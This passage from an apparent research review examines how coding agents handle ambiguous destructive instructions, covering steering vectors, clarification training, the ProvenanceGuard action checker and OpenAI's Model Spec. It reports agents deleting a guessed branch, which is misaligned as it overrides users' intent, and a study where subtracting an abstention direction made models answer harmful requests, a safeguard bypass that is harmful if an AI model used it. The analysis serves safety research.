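That depends on whether the model keeps removing the rival reading. If the removal happens only once, the intended reading stays at its original strength, so later text can overturn it more easily than if an added signal had strengthened it. For example, a command that lists the branches by age could revive the "untouched" reading and lead the agent to delete *search-2024*.

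A projection that runs at every later step would also delete the revived reading. But it would still delete that reading if the user wrote, "Sorry, I meant the one nobody has touched." It cannot distinguish a correction from misleading text, since both add to the same direction. The protection is also uncertain, because later layers may recover a linearly erased reading by nonlinear means.

If a prompt instead adds a signal, later text can still change how the agent interprets the task, so the agent remains open to corrections but also to a misleading comment in a file. Near a tipping point like those Bigelow and colleagues describe, a small amount of new text could change the agent's choice.

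Both methods require the developer to know what the user meant, and the hidden state may not contain that information. Removal makes more sense for actions that are wrong under every reading, such as deleting a protected branch, because the developer can exclude them without knowing which branch the user had in mind. Even then, a permission rule outside the model seems safer. Ji and colleagues suggest having the operating system block destructive commands or require outside confirmation, which would work regardless of the model's hidden states.

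### Steering towards caution

A developer might steer the agent towards caution without changing how it interprets the instruction. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one kind of caution can be changed without affecting another. The two kinds are abstention, which is declining to answer because the model can't do so reliably, and refusal, which is declining because an answer would be unsafe.

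The study used three sets of unanswerable questions: questions about a passage that lacked the answer, unsolvable maths problems, and questions with a false premise. For each set, it computed a steering vector that points from answerable to unanswerable questions, then found the single direction that best matched all three. It derived a separate refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.25 to 0.68 in the three models tested, which had 8 to 12 billion parameters.

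Adding the abstention direction made the models abstain on 78–100% of answerable questions that they had previously tried to answer. Adding a random direction of the same length did so on at most 13%. But the added caution was poorly judged. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that there was no record of any such person, although the answer is Cleopatra. An agent steered in this way might falsely report that the project has no old branches.

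Subtracting the abstention direction was more dangerous. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, such as one for a manual on escaping from prison. After the subtraction, they answered 72–100% of these requests, even though the direction came entirely from harmless questions. A classifier judged 84% of Llama's responses harmful, 36% of Qwen's and 94% of Gemma's, compared with at most 6% for the random direction.

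One remedy is to project the refusal direction out of the abstention direction before subtracting what remains. This substantially weakened the effect in Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama the share of harmful requests answered fell only from 88% to 87%. Two directions can therefore affect the same behaviour even when they are at right angles, presumably because later layers combine them.

The steering was strong, with an added vector 65% as long as a typical hidden state in Llama and Qwen, and a weaker one might do less harm. The results also cover only answers to single prompts. Still, a developer who subtracts a caution direction to stop an agent from asking needless questions should check whether the agent still refuses harmful requests. Adding the direction may not produce good questions, because an agent can abstain by stopping without asking anything.

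### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used rewards to train models to ask clarifying questions. Their method, CIGAsk, treats when to ask and what to ask as separate skills. One test question, about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019, is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" A model that was only prompted to ask wrote, "Could you provide more context?", got nothing useful from the reply and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

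The reward for what to ask compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | question and reply) − log P(correct answer | question without reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and if it leaves the probability unchanged, the gain is zero. A frozen copy of the model computes these probabilities, so the standard doesn't shift as training changes the model.

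The reward for when to ask is 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and −0.3 for not asking. Asking about a clear question also gets −0.3, while answering it directly earns no bonus. A third reward depends on the accuracy of the final answer.

The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports, with F1 as the measure of accuracy.

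| Training | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, free to ask or answer | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for what to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

With only a prompt, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Training corrected this, but the model still asked about some clear questions, and these requests add up because most questions are clear. About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. Out of 100 questions with that mix, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would be needless. That rate may be acceptable before an irreversible deletion, but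 not before every command.

The user in these experiments was another language model that knew the intended question and cooperated. Real users may give vague replies or none. The training also requires each question to be labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous.

### Choosing a question by what it reveals

The reward for what to ask is based on information gain, the amount by which a reply is expected to reduce uncertainty. If the three branches are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An answer to "Which of the three?" removes all of it. For "Is it *checkout-v1*?", there is a one in three chance that the answer is yes, which also removes all the uncertainty. A no leaves two candidates, or 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1.58 − 2/3 ≈ 0.92 bits. A reply to "Can you tell me more?" may not reduce the uncertainty at all.

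In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to agents that use tools. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. Its reward was how much the question and reply raised the probability of the user's true goal, or zero if it didn't ask. During training, a simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that generic ones would earn little.

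On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, the clarifier raised the average success of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. Success peaked at a moderate limit on the number of questions, then levelled off or fell at higher limits.

Better clarifying questions could not have helped much, at least for the weaker agents. One of them succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier and 17.8% with it. Given the user's full intention at the start, it still succeeded on only 18.0%, so missing information explained few of its failures.

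The timing is a more serious problem for destructive commands. The clarifier steps in after a tool call has returned a result, which is early enough if the agent has only listed the branches but too late if it has deleted one. The reward also measures uncertainty but ignores how much damage a mistake could do. If an agent responds as little to possible damage as those in Ji and colleagues' tests, it would need some extra reason to ask before deleting a branch.

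*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) proposes a prompt for developers who can't train the model. At each step, the model rates how incomplete the request is, separately from its confidence in the next action, and requests clarification if the incompleteness rating reaches 0.5. Separate ratings make sense because an agent can be confident about how to delete a branch even when the request doesn't specify which one.

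The results varied a lot. In simulated household tasks, half of which had a vague goal, GPT-5.1 caught 48.4% of the vague goals, and 93.8% of the tasks it asked about were vague. In a shopping simulation where half the goals were also vague, it caught 10.5%, and only 26.7% of the tasks it asked about were vague, which is worse than asking at random. Across five models and five benchmarks, task success averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.6% when the prompt asked only for confidence in the action. Matsnev attributes the drop to models spending reasoning on the extra assessment instead of the task.

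### Tracing an action back to the request

ProvenanceGuard, a system from She and colleagues, checks an agent's proposed action from outside. Before the agent runs a command that would change anything, another model looks for evidence in three stages:

1. Does the chosen tool serve the request?
2. Can each detail of the command be traced to the request or to an earlier result?
3. Does the same evidence support a different action equally well?

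A command to delete *search-2024* passes the first two checks, since the user asked for a deletion and the name comes from the list of branches. It fails the third because the evidence supports deleting *checkout-v1* just as well. The system then blocks the command, and the agent can ask the user. The third check hides the proposed command from the checking model, which might otherwise find reasons to approve it.

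She and her colleagues ran the checks with 11 different models on recorded agent runs. In 148 runs with an unjustified action, mostly on underspecified requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% on average. A single prompt asking a model to judge the action missed 44.3%, and a single prompt that asked about the evidence missed 14.7%. On 62 runs from a second benchmark, where the errors were mainly wrong tools or wrong details, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% and the simple prompt 32.4%.

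ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful runs on the second benchmark, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. On the first, there was no significant increase in needless interruptions, but the test included only 34 acceptable runs.

Its third condition is very strict, because almost every instruction leaves something open. Even "Delete *checkout-v1*" doesn't specify whether to delete the copy on the user's computer, the one on the server or both. The checking model has to decide which differences matter, and a cautious one could block nearly everything. Because the tests used recorded runs, they also don't show how often an agent would finish the task after a block.

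But this approach has a clear safety advantage over vectors and projections. The checking model works out the rival readings from the text, so they don't need to exist in the agent's hidden state. When it makes a mistake, a developer can see which piece of evidence it relied on.

### Developers' published rules

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discusses a case much like the branches, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wanted the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

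OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

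In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the revised Spec. The article also compares the Spec to the constitution that Anthropic uses to guide its models.

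Using context is good advice, but the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests went wrong by using context to infer a plausible target and then acting on it. In the branch example, context narrows "the old one" only to three candidates, so a rule for using context also has to require the agent to stop there and ask.
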